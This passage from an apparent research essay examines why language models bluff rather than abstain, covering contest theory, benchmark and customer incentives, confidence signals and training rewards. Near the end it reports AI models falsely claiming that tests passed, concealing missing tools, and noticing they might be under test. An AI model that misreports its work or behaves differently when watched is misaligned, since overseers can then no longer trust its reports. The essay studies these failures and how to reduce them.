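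Later research has cast doubt on that finding. Brown, Harlow and Starks measured risk from monthly returns, which gave them only six data points for each half-year. In 2001 Busse repeated the test with daily returns, found no such shift and attributed the earlier result to a bias in the monthly measure. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* raises the separate objection that researchers had mostly ignored how the leading funds would respond. If leaders also change their risk, comparing them with laggards can't show what either group did on its own.

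Risk-taking is easier to see in weightlifting because athletes must announce a weight before they try to lift it. A heavier weight earns more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so researchers can observe the risk an athlete chose as well as the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analysed 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Athletes get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their best successful attempt at each counts.

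Athletes announced heavier weights when they were behind, but not when they were far behind. The same athlete announced about 1.8 kilograms more in sixth place than in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates, which don't correct for how earlier attempts affect an athlete's rank, put the difference at about 0.9 kilograms. Below sixth place the announcements fell again, and from about seventeenth place they were no higher than the leader's. Contest theory can explain this pattern. In the earlier example, a challenger 10 points behind instead of 2 would win less than once in a thousand attempts even after gambling. The announcements also rose noticeably between third place and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals.

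An athlete was also at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Caution therefore only partly explains why leaders' results differed from those of their pursuers.

### When a contest picks the wrong winner

Organisers often use contests to find the most able person, and gambling can make contests worse at this. In the example with one challenger, the more able contestant wins 92% of the time if both play safe, but only 74% if the challenger gambles.

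A larger field makes the problem much worse. Suppose the ablest contestant faces ten challengers, each 2 points behind on average. If all eleven play safe, the ablest wins about 66% of the time. If the challengers gamble and the ablest still plays safe, that falls to about 9%, no better than drawing lots, because one of the ten is very likely to get an exceptionally good result. The rule that the leader should play safe no longer holds, since gambling too raises the ablest contestant's chance to about 23%, though someone else still wins about three times out of four.

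Hvide and Kristiansen studied this problem in *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003), using a model in which contestants choose only how much risk to take. They found that an organiser may select better by admitting fewer contestants or by restricting their quality. Restricting quality can help because stronger rivals raise the score needed to win, which can make gambling more attractive. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a firm choosing a chief executive. If the internal candidates already compete fiercely, inviting outsiders increases risk-taking without improving the expected quality of the winner. If outsiders are less likely to be capable than internal candidates, inviting them can make the expected winner worse, even though the best candidate might be among them. Forecasting competitions in which only first place counts face the same problem.

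Contests can also select for willingness to take risks. In the model in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017), if the prize is large enough, a less able contestant who is more willing to take risks can win at least as often as a more able but cautious one. A laboratory experiment confirmed that willingness to take risks could make up for lower ability.

### Contests that don't produce gambling

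Several models predict that weak contestants will play safe rather than gamble. In *Skewing the odds*, contestants can choose any pattern of results that their ability allows, and scores can't fall below a minimum. A weak contestant can get a few outstanding results only by accepting more very poor ones, which would lose even to other weak contestants. If the gap in ability is large enough, weak contestants stop trying to beat the strong ones and choose low-risk strategies, and the contest sorts everyone correctly by ability.

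Overconfidence can also reduce risk-taking. Jacober and Santos-Pinto studied two equally able players who both overestimate their own ability. If the error is large, each believes they are well ahead and so plays safe, as a leader would. If it is small, both still choose the high-risk strategy, as fully rational players would. Risk-taking in this model therefore depends on where contestants think they stand, and they may be badly wrong.

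Hvide's prediction of maximum risk and minimum effort also depends on gambles having unlimited downside. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, added the rule that output can't fall below zero. Contestants then need some output before they have anything to gamble with, so effort is still worthwhile. In large enough contests, they work harder under this rule than they would if they couldn't gamble.

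Extra spread can even be desirable. Fang and colleagues point out that a research contest needs only one excellent design, so daring entrants are likely to produce a better winner than cautious ones, and the failures do little harm. That argument is weaker for a language model that bluffs, because users receive its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### What must hold for the argument to apply to AI

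The evidence applies to AI only if someone chooses how much risk to take, would be rewarded for ranking higher, and can make the result more variable.

These findings about contests are a poor fit for a model answering a question. The model is usually not competing against a known rival, and right-or-wrong marking gives it no way to take more risk while keeping the same average mark. If its chance of being right is 30%, its average mark is 0.3 and the spread of its marks is fixed too. A training algorithm isn't trying to win either, although its formula might still favour long shots. The closest match is a developer deciding which version of a model to build or release. Developers are people, and they may respond to rankings as the finance professionals did, who took more risk for a ranking that paid them nothing. But the students' gambling without a rival, or against their own interests,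 reflects human psychology, and similar rewards alone are not a reason to expect it from an algorithm.

Risk-taking also depends on the size of the prizes and how they are divided among the ranks. If first place on an AI leaderboard brings most of the customers, contest theory predicts that developers just behind the leader will take risks. It predicts caution if the top five do about equally well and an unreliable model ruins its maker's reputation, because the prizes are then more like those in Wuhan that singled out last place.

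Bluffing is also a weak way to add spread, because lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out. In the invented test of 100 questions, the guessing model made 40 guesses, each with one chance in four of being right, so luck gives its accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With the same habits, the standard deviation would be 5 points on a test of 30 questions and only 0.4 points on a test of 4,000. A developer who is several points behind on a long test therefore needs a gamble that affects many answers at once, such as an untried training method.

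Guessing already raises a model's average score when only accuracy counts, so the contest argument adds most when wrong answers lose points. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a model trails a rival by 5 points with 40 questions left on which it could guess or abstain. If its guesses are right 25% of the time, answering all 40 would lose 20 points on average and would almost never put it ahead. If they are right 45% of the time, answering all 40 would lose only 4 points on average and would give it about an 8% chance of overtaking the rival, while abstaining would give it no chance. A penalty would therefore still deter wild guesses, but a developer who cared only about first place might prefer a model that took guesses almost as likely to be right as wrong.

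## The case that scoring is not the main cause

According to both the scoring argument and the contest argument, models bluff because they are rewarded for it. Some critics reply that a language model can't tell when it is guessing, so no reward could teach it to stop. Others accept that models guess but deny that this is gambling, or doubt that models have any attitude to risk. Another objection is that if customers prefer confident answers, companies will supply them whatever the benchmarks reward.

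### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer learns which pieces of text tend to occur together, not which statements are true. The training text strongly favours one continuation when a question concerns a famous person, but weakly favours many when it concerns an obscure one. On their account, the network can't treat that weakness as a sign of missing information, because it can't distinguish a rare truth from an invention. It still has to produce something, so it produces words that fit. "I don't know" is just another phrase that it has learned to use in certain contexts, so rewarding the phrase would make it more common without tying it to gaps in the model's information.

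The evidence comes from a checking program called a Licensing Oracle, which compares each answer with a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. Without the checker, the model kept producing falsehoods, even when prompts or extra training encouraged it to abstain. But if the database is right, a filter that passes only confirmed statements will stop false ones whatever happens inside the model. The experiment shows that a database is a good safeguard, but not that the model has no sign of its own uncertainty.

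Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical version of the objection in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible models and questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. They also use Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. A model that always answers yes or no to this question must make infinitely many errors, because if it made finitely many, a list of corrections would turn it into the procedure Turing proved impossible.

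These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model that can't answer a question correctly doesn't have to bluff. Turing's problem forces errors only on a model that must say yes or no, because one that may also say "I don't know" can decline the cases it can't settle. Kalai and colleagues point out that knowing one's limits can take much less computation than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. Mohsin and colleagues also list scoring that treats uncertainty as error among the causes of hallucination, so they don't treat limits and incentives as rival explanations.

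Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can abstain at the right moments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o first had to answer all of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. In about 90% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence.

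The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence in the earlier round predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant information. The comparison with wording matters most here, because a model that had only learned to say a phrase like "I don't know" in certain contexts should abstain based on how a question is worded.

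To test for cause and effect, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity they could alter. They averaged this activity over 25 questions on which the model had high confidence, did the same for 25 on which it had low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference while the model worked on other questions reduced abstentions to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised them to 66.5%. However, the researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the difference may reflect a tendency to abstain as well as uncertainty.

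GPT-4o's confidence was a good signal of whether it would be right, but it used that signal poorly when choosing which questions to answer. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only about five percentage points more than when it answered everything. By a rough estimate, if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, it should have been right more than 90% of the time. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, too few for the researchers to analyse.

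*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the signal gets lost. The researchers gave ten smaller models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. When the best opening that starts an answer scored higher than the best opening like "I don't know", the model nearly always went on to answer.

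This margin was usually higher for answerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions they could answer. But it was also positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions (ranging from 11% to 41% across models).

The margin is the sum of contributions from hundreds of small components. To find which ones matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question, while pushing every gate open or every gate closed. The components whose gates resisted this push made up the "commit-abstain circuit", typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even when the researchers amplified them a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable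 questions.

A small separate program that read the circuit's contributions was right 81% of the time about whether to answer, compared with 69% for the models. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The same kind of program reading randomly chosen components did no better than the models. On two benchmarks not used to train it, the gain over the models shrank to about seven percentage points, so part of the improvement was specific to the original tests.

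These results contradict the claim that a transformer has no internal trace of which questions it can't answer. They are less relevant to bluffing about birthdays, because Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that have no available answer rather than answerable questions that a model gets wrong. The results also don't show why the abstaining components are weak. Training that rewarded guessing could have weakened them, but the researchers didn't compare models before and after such training.

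Other findings partly support the structural objection. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions about people's preferences that the given information doesn't settle. Models filled the gaps with assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Giving them an explicit option to express uncertainty stopped this in some settings but not others, which suggests that models sometimes don't notice that the information leaves the answer open. Asking a model how sure it is may not help much either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's reported confidence tracks whether it will stick to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

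A decisive test would use questions whose wording doesn't hint at whether the model knows the answer. An experimenter could reward a model for abstaining appropriately on other subjects, then ask it about pairs of equally obscure people, only one of whom appears in its training data. If it abstained equally often on both, Ackermann and Emanuilov would be right that it had only learned a phrase. If it abstained mainly on the people missing from its training data, the reward would have taught it to use a real signal of what it knows.

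### Guessing without gambling

The next objection is that models do respond to incentives but shouldn't be compared to gamblers. Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the most cautious and the most reckless test-takers will both guess. The fact that models on a leaderboard guess is therefore no evidence that any of them is risk-seeking.

Attitudes to risk start to matter when an error costs L points, because there are now three possible outcomes. Let u(x) be the value that a test-taker places on a score of x, and p the chance that the answer is right. Answering is better than abstaining if

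p > (u(0) − u(−L)) / (u(1) − u(−L))

If a wrong answer loses L points, a risk-neutral test-taker should answer only when the chance of being right is at least L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points. The threshold rises to 86% for someone who minds losing 3 points as much as a risk-neutral person minds losing 6, and falls to 60% for someone who treats the penalty as a loss of only 1.5.

GPT-4o's behaviour in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues can be read this way. It showed no sign of favouring guesses that were unlikely to be right. It was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A risk-neutral test-taker would switch at that point if the penalty for an error were about 3.3 points, although the prompt included only an instruction to be cautious and no stated penalty.

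The objection doesn't weaken the scoring argument, which doesn't assume that the model is risk-seeking. It does limit the contest argument, which now holds only as a claim about developers.

Some evidence suggests that people in that position behave as contest theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race between AI developers and chose a safe or unsafe option each round. Those behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. Participants were also more likely to choose it again after a round in which both sides had chosen it. But they were volunteers in a game, and choosing an abstract unsafe option is a different decision from releasing a model that bluffs.

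To test whether a model itself seeks risk, a researcher would state a penalty for wrong answers, estimate the model's confidence separately, and find the confidence level at which it starts to answer. The separate estimate is needed because overconfidence looks like risk-seeking. A model that answers when it is right only 60% of the time, despite a penalty of 3, may be overestimating its chances at 80%. Among developers, evidence of risk-seeking would be a company that trails narrowly and releases a model with more variable results and a lower expected score. Neither the scoring argument nor ordinary profit-seeking readily explains that choice.

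### Whether models have attitudes to risk

A model may have an attitude to risk even if right-or-wrong scoring can't reveal it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people's choices about risk follow well-known patterns. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

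Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for this pattern, in 2,550 decisions. Each scenario offered three options with the same average result: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. One version of each scenario stressed an opportunity and the other a threat. In the sports scenario, for instance, the model coached a team that was either level or 15 points behind with two minutes to play. The models chose as follows:

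| Scenario | Safe option, opportunity | Safe option, threat | Riskiest option, opportunity | Riskiest option, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

The effect of a threat varied with the scenario. In the championship, the models seemed to gamble as a trailing contestant would, but the threat of a declining industry made them more cautious about their careers, and threats made little difference to the merger. When Payne removed the stories and posed the same choices in mathematical notation, two OpenAI models almost always called the options equivalent. When he made them choose, they took the safe option every time. A general tendency to take risks, or to take them when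 losing, would have shown up there too.

The championship scenario also changes more than the framing. In a level game, even half a point wins the title, so the safe option is the best way to win. For a team 15 points behind, none of the options comes close to changing the result, so it has no numerical reason to prefer the gamble. The models may have followed a convention in sports writing that a losing team attacks.

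Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used repeated play instead of stories. Six models played Texas Hold'em poker at tables of six, in 30 sessions of 100 hands for each setting. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to bet before the shared cards appeared. At tables where all the players were copies of one model, this rate ranged from about 18% for the most cautious models to about 45% for GPT-5.4. Most models kept much the same habits when they played against the others. At these mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of all hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had become even more cautious, won 8.1%.

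The models differ consistently in how boldly they play. Some of this may be taste, but a model may also bet often because it overrates its cards. A model can also win many hands without winning much money. GPT-5.4's average gain from a winning hand fell from 413 chips when it played copies of itself to 130 at mixed tables.

Rong and colleagues also gave one player 500 or 100 chips while the others had 1,000. Most models then bet less often. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less when it was very short of chips, and Gemini hardly changed. The poker instructions offered no prize for finishing first, so a player with few chips had no contest to win by gambling. These results therefore need not contradict the championship result, in which the losing side gambled. The experiment shows that a poor position alone doesn't make models take more risks, but it doesn't test how they respond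 to payment by rank.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models followed more extreme policies than human players did in simulated races between AI developers. Experiments with people may therefore be a poor guide to how models would behave in the same contest.

None of these experiments measured bluffing on factual questions. A better test would keep the questions and the scoring rule fixed, and vary only whether the prompt describes the model as ahead or behind. Its rank would have no effect on its score, so if a model gave more unsupported answers when described as behind, the wording alone would have made it take more risk. Researchers could also check whether models that take more risks in poker bluff more on factual questions. If they don't, it would be misleading to describe a model as generally cautious or risk-taking.

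### What customers want

The commercial objection is that benchmarks reflect what the market wants, so changing them would alter little. People use chatbots to get answers, and if a company's model often says "I don't know", they may switch to one that always answers. Better estimates of uncertainty can also cost money. Comparing ten answers to the same question, for example, takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that developers could do more to limit hallucination but put speed and scale first.

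*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the objection. In the study, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions with prepared replies that were true answers, made-up answers or refusals, and rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They liked true answers best and refusals least, with a bare refusal scoring about 1.2. They preferred made-up answers to refusals even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the true ones.

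Participants also rated the answers that the refusing system did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People's preferences can affect training as well as sales, because developers use people's ratings to train models. If raters prefer an invented answer to a refusal, training on their ratings could teach a model to bluff even without accuracy benchmarks.

Refusing lowered overall satisfaction only slightly, however. When the system refused only twice and explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information, satisfaction with the refusals rose to 1.91. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was then 3.21, compared with 3.38 for a system that never refused. With four refusals, the explanations made no clear difference. The researchers also chose which questions the system would refuse without regard to whether the model would have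 been wrong. A well-calibrated model would mainly replace false answers with refusals, which would lower satisfaction less. Satisfaction would still fall somewhat, since the figures imply that made-up answers scored about 3.0.

Satisfaction in a short session is a limited measure of what customers want. The participants did not have to act on the answers and were not harmed by wrong ones. People may also benefit from expressions of doubt they don't enjoy reading. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and others with AI search answers, in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made users' own answers more accurate. These hedges also made users less confident in the AI's answers and less willing to act on them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings.

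Instead of bluffing or refusing, a model can also give a less specific answer, such as a season rather than a date. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes training models to do this, with mixed results. After training, a version of the model Qwen gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. A version of Gemma gave more correct answers than before, but it also gave more incorrect ones, and these outnumbered the correct answers.

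The argument about computing requirements is weaker than the argument about customers' preferences. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probability of a single answer, and Nguyen and colleagues read their signal before the model had written anything, so neither method requires the model to answer repeatedly. But these methods were tested on short answers or on a single decision to reply, and a long report with dozens of claims could require much more checking.

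Commercial incentives don't seem to favour bluffing in every case either. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often than the older o4-mini, suggests that the company saw some commercial value in a model that abstains when uncertain, perhaps because wrong answers cost its business customers money.

A company could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen customers a version of its model that abstains where it would probably be wrong, then comparing how many customers in each group still use and pay for the product several months later. If customers left the cautious version in large numbers, developers would have a commercial reason to keep models guessing even if benchmarks changed. If customers stayed, and developers still released the version that guesses more whenever it ranked higher, the leaderboard would be the more likely cause.

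## Does training on right-or-wrong rewards make models bluff more?

A binary reward gives no credit for abstaining, so training on it should make models abstain less. In experiments, small open models abstained much less often after such training than before. Yet several recent commercial models, which also go through reinforcement learning, make fewer errors than their predecessors. Both findings can be true if the harm from binary rewards depends on training details that developers can change.

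### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect on questions that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the 40,307 mathematics competition problems in the DeepScaleR dataset so that they had no solution. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or delete the question itself. It could also leave a problem unchanged if none of these changes would look plausible.

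In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and then erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The rewritten version leaves out "beginning with 1". The numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 missing, or from 27 to 44 with 37 missing, so the problem no longer has a single answer. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

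Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's rewrites by hand and judged 87% of them unanswerable, as intended. Some training problems therefore still had answers, but the final test used 246 problems that people had verified.

The researchers trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two small models that had already learned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the standard version of the training, every problem had an answer. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but a correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

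Shi and colleagues then counted how often the models gave that reply to three sets of unanswerable questions: their own set of 246 problems, 600 human-written math word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

Abstention fell substantially in all four models. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Some abstention rates fell by more than 80%, a loss that the researchers call the hallucination tax. But those rates were low before training. Averaged over the three sets, the models abstained on at most about 20% of the questions, so they were already giving most of the unfounded answers, and would add only about 20 more per 100 questions if they stopped abstaining entirely.

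In another version, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After training, the models abstained on these shares of the unanswerable questions:

| Model | Training | UMWP word problems | SelfAware factual questions | Rewritten competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 1% | 1% | 1% |
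| | 10% unanswerable | 81% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 85% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Standard | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Standard | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 4% | 35% | 1% |

Three of the models ended up far more cautious than they were before any of this training. The smallest barely changed on mathematics, but it reached an average of about 90% when the researchers raised the share of unanswerable problems to 30%.

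The models usually lost little accuracy. They lost between 0 and 5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and up to 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% when half of the training problems were unanswerable.

The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. The SelfAware test contained only unanswerable questions, and all five tests of answerable questions were mainly mathematical. A model that abstained on every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware, so the 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't show whether it could tell which factual questions were answerable. The researchers also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as an abstention, so a model that explained what information was missing without using those words would have counted as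 failing to abstain.

### No answer, or no knowledge of the answer

Careful reading is enough to show that the blackboard problem has no single answer. A stranger's birthday does have an answer, so a model that lacks it has to judge the limits of its own knowledge. A model might be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

Shi and colleagues studied questions without answers, so the hallucination tax is only indirect evidence about bluffs on facts such as birthdays. A model that fills in a missing condition without saying so may have overlooked the gap rather than bluffed.

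*KARL* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it covers short factual questions that do have answers. Training with a binary reward made models more accurate, including on kinds of question outside the training data. As the scoring argument predicts, the models also stopped abstaining altogether and guessed when they didn't know, which led to a high rate of wrong answers.

### Reasoning models in 2025

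Concern about this side effect grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card, a safety report on the two models, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. For o3 the figures were 59% and 33%, and for o4-mini they were 36% and 48%.

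OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall than o1, and so made more correct claims and more false ones. This is consistent with o3 being more willing to guess. But o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding it.

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published the same year, compares reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. It combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should abstain from answering. Ravikumar reports that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects that the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair can differ in their training examples as well as their rewards.

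Yao and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025). Models trained first to imitate worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less. Hallucination problems appeared when developers skipped the imitation stage, or trained a model only to imitate another model's reasoning. This suggests that the binary reward alone does not determine how much a model hallucinates.

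### Newer models that make fewer errors

The 2025 increase did not become a steady trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

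These figures may be better than what users typically get, because each score in OpenAI's launch announcement is the best result at any level of reasoning effort, according to Fortune (2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

An outside test gives stronger evidence about questions a model can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which means it almost always declined to answer when it didn't have the right answer. So a modern commercial model can be highly capable without bluffing on most of the questions it would get wrong.

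Results for Anthropic's models are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, by less than the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 would still score higher than Mythos 5 on an accuracy leaderboard, where only correct answers affect the score.

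Models that carry out tasks can also bluff about their work, such as by reporting that a program passed its tests when they never ran them. A binary reward may encourage this if the checker examines only the program and not the model's report, because an honest report of failure then gets no more reward than a false report of success.

Anthropic searched several models' attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it found such reports in 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1. The search flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

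OpenAI found a similar improvement. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, and a monitoring program flagged minor misbehaviour in 19.5% of Sol's responses and 13.6% of Astra's. This category includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, among other faults. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so part of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

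These results show that extensive reinforcement learning doesn't have to increase bluffing. Developers change many things between models, though, so the results don't show that a plain binary reward is harmless. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning, and Astra's training penalises cheating. Astra may therefore behave better partly because OpenAI moved away from rewards based only on whether the final answer is right.

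### Other explanations for the lost caution

The training questions may matter as much as the reward. In Shi and colleagues' standard training, every problem had an answer, so abstaining was never the right response. Replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones reversed the effect, even though abstaining on the other nine-tenths still earned nothing.

But this change affected the rewards as well as the questions. On unanswerable problems, the checker gave "I don't know" a reward of 1, in effect treating it as the correct answer. If the researchers had added the same problems but given every reply to them a reward of 0, the models would have had no reason to become more cautious. The experiment shows that abstaining has to be rewarded somewhere in training. Even with this change, models still have an incentive to guess when a problem has an answer they can't find.

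Adding unanswerable questions doesn't work reliably either. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training search agents, models that look up information before they answer, on a mix that included unanswerable questions. Agents trained from scratch became too cautious, and one abstained 52.2% of the time. Agents that had first learned from examples remained overconfident and kept answering the unanswerable questions. The same kind of training data can therefore produce too much caution or too little, depending on the starting model.

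A prompt can also make a model abstain less often without any training, as Kalai and colleagues showed with GPT-5-mini. Comparing a model before and after training is therefore reliable only if the researchers use the same prompt both times. Shi and colleagues explicitly allowed the models to reply "I don't know", so a prompt that forced them to answer can't explain the hallucination tax.

Longer reasoning is a more serious alternative explanation. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which models received requests that required a tool, such as a search engine, but had no suitable one. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to use a tool that wasn't there, although the training involved no tools. The same error also became more common when the researchers merely prompted a model to reason before answering, without changing any reward. The training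 result looks like a habit of always producing something, learned from mathematics and carried over to other tasks, but longer reasoning could also have caused it.

AbstentionBench supports the same conclusion. Giving models more room to reason made them worse at judging when to abstain, because they used it to invent information missing from the question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small errors may also build up over a long chain of reasoning until the model can't recover. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned that guessing is rewarded.

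However, reasoning can also reveal that a question has no answer. After training that included unanswerable problems, one of the models in the study by Shi and colleagues worked through the blackboard problem, noticed that many sets of numbers would fit, and replied "I don't know". So more reasoning doesn't always make a model less cautious. The effect may depend on whether the model has learned to stop when a fact is missing or to fill it in.

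Wang and colleagues changed both the rewards and the training problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and made a quarter of the mathematical problems unanswerable. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, one version of this training reduced the wrong answers of the small model Qwen3-4B from 65.9% to 18.8% and raised its correct answers from 33.7% to 41.2%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

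A second model, MiMo-7B, became more cautious before it became noticeably more accurate, with its rate of wrong answers dropping sharply within the first 40 steps of training. MiMo had already gone through reinforcement learning at its developer, Xiaomi, yet it recognised 40.6% of the rewritten competition problems as unanswerable before Wang and colleagues trained it. So reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model unable to abstain. But because Wang and colleagues changed the questions and the reward together, we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

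### Changing only the reward

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same prompts and the same amount of training. One would earn 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The other would also lose a point for each error. The questions would include some that the model can answer, some that it can't, and some that have no answer. The researchers would also test the original model, since a difference between the copies could mean either that the binary reward increases bluffing or that the penalty reduces it. They would record how long each copy reasons and test both in ordinary, unscored conversations.

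The mix of questions matters because a binary reward favours guessing only on questions the model sometimes gets right. If the model never finds the right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so the reward favours neither. The reward can therefore produce bluffs about facts the model doesn't know at all only if the habit of guessing spreads from questions where it sometimes works to questions where it never does.

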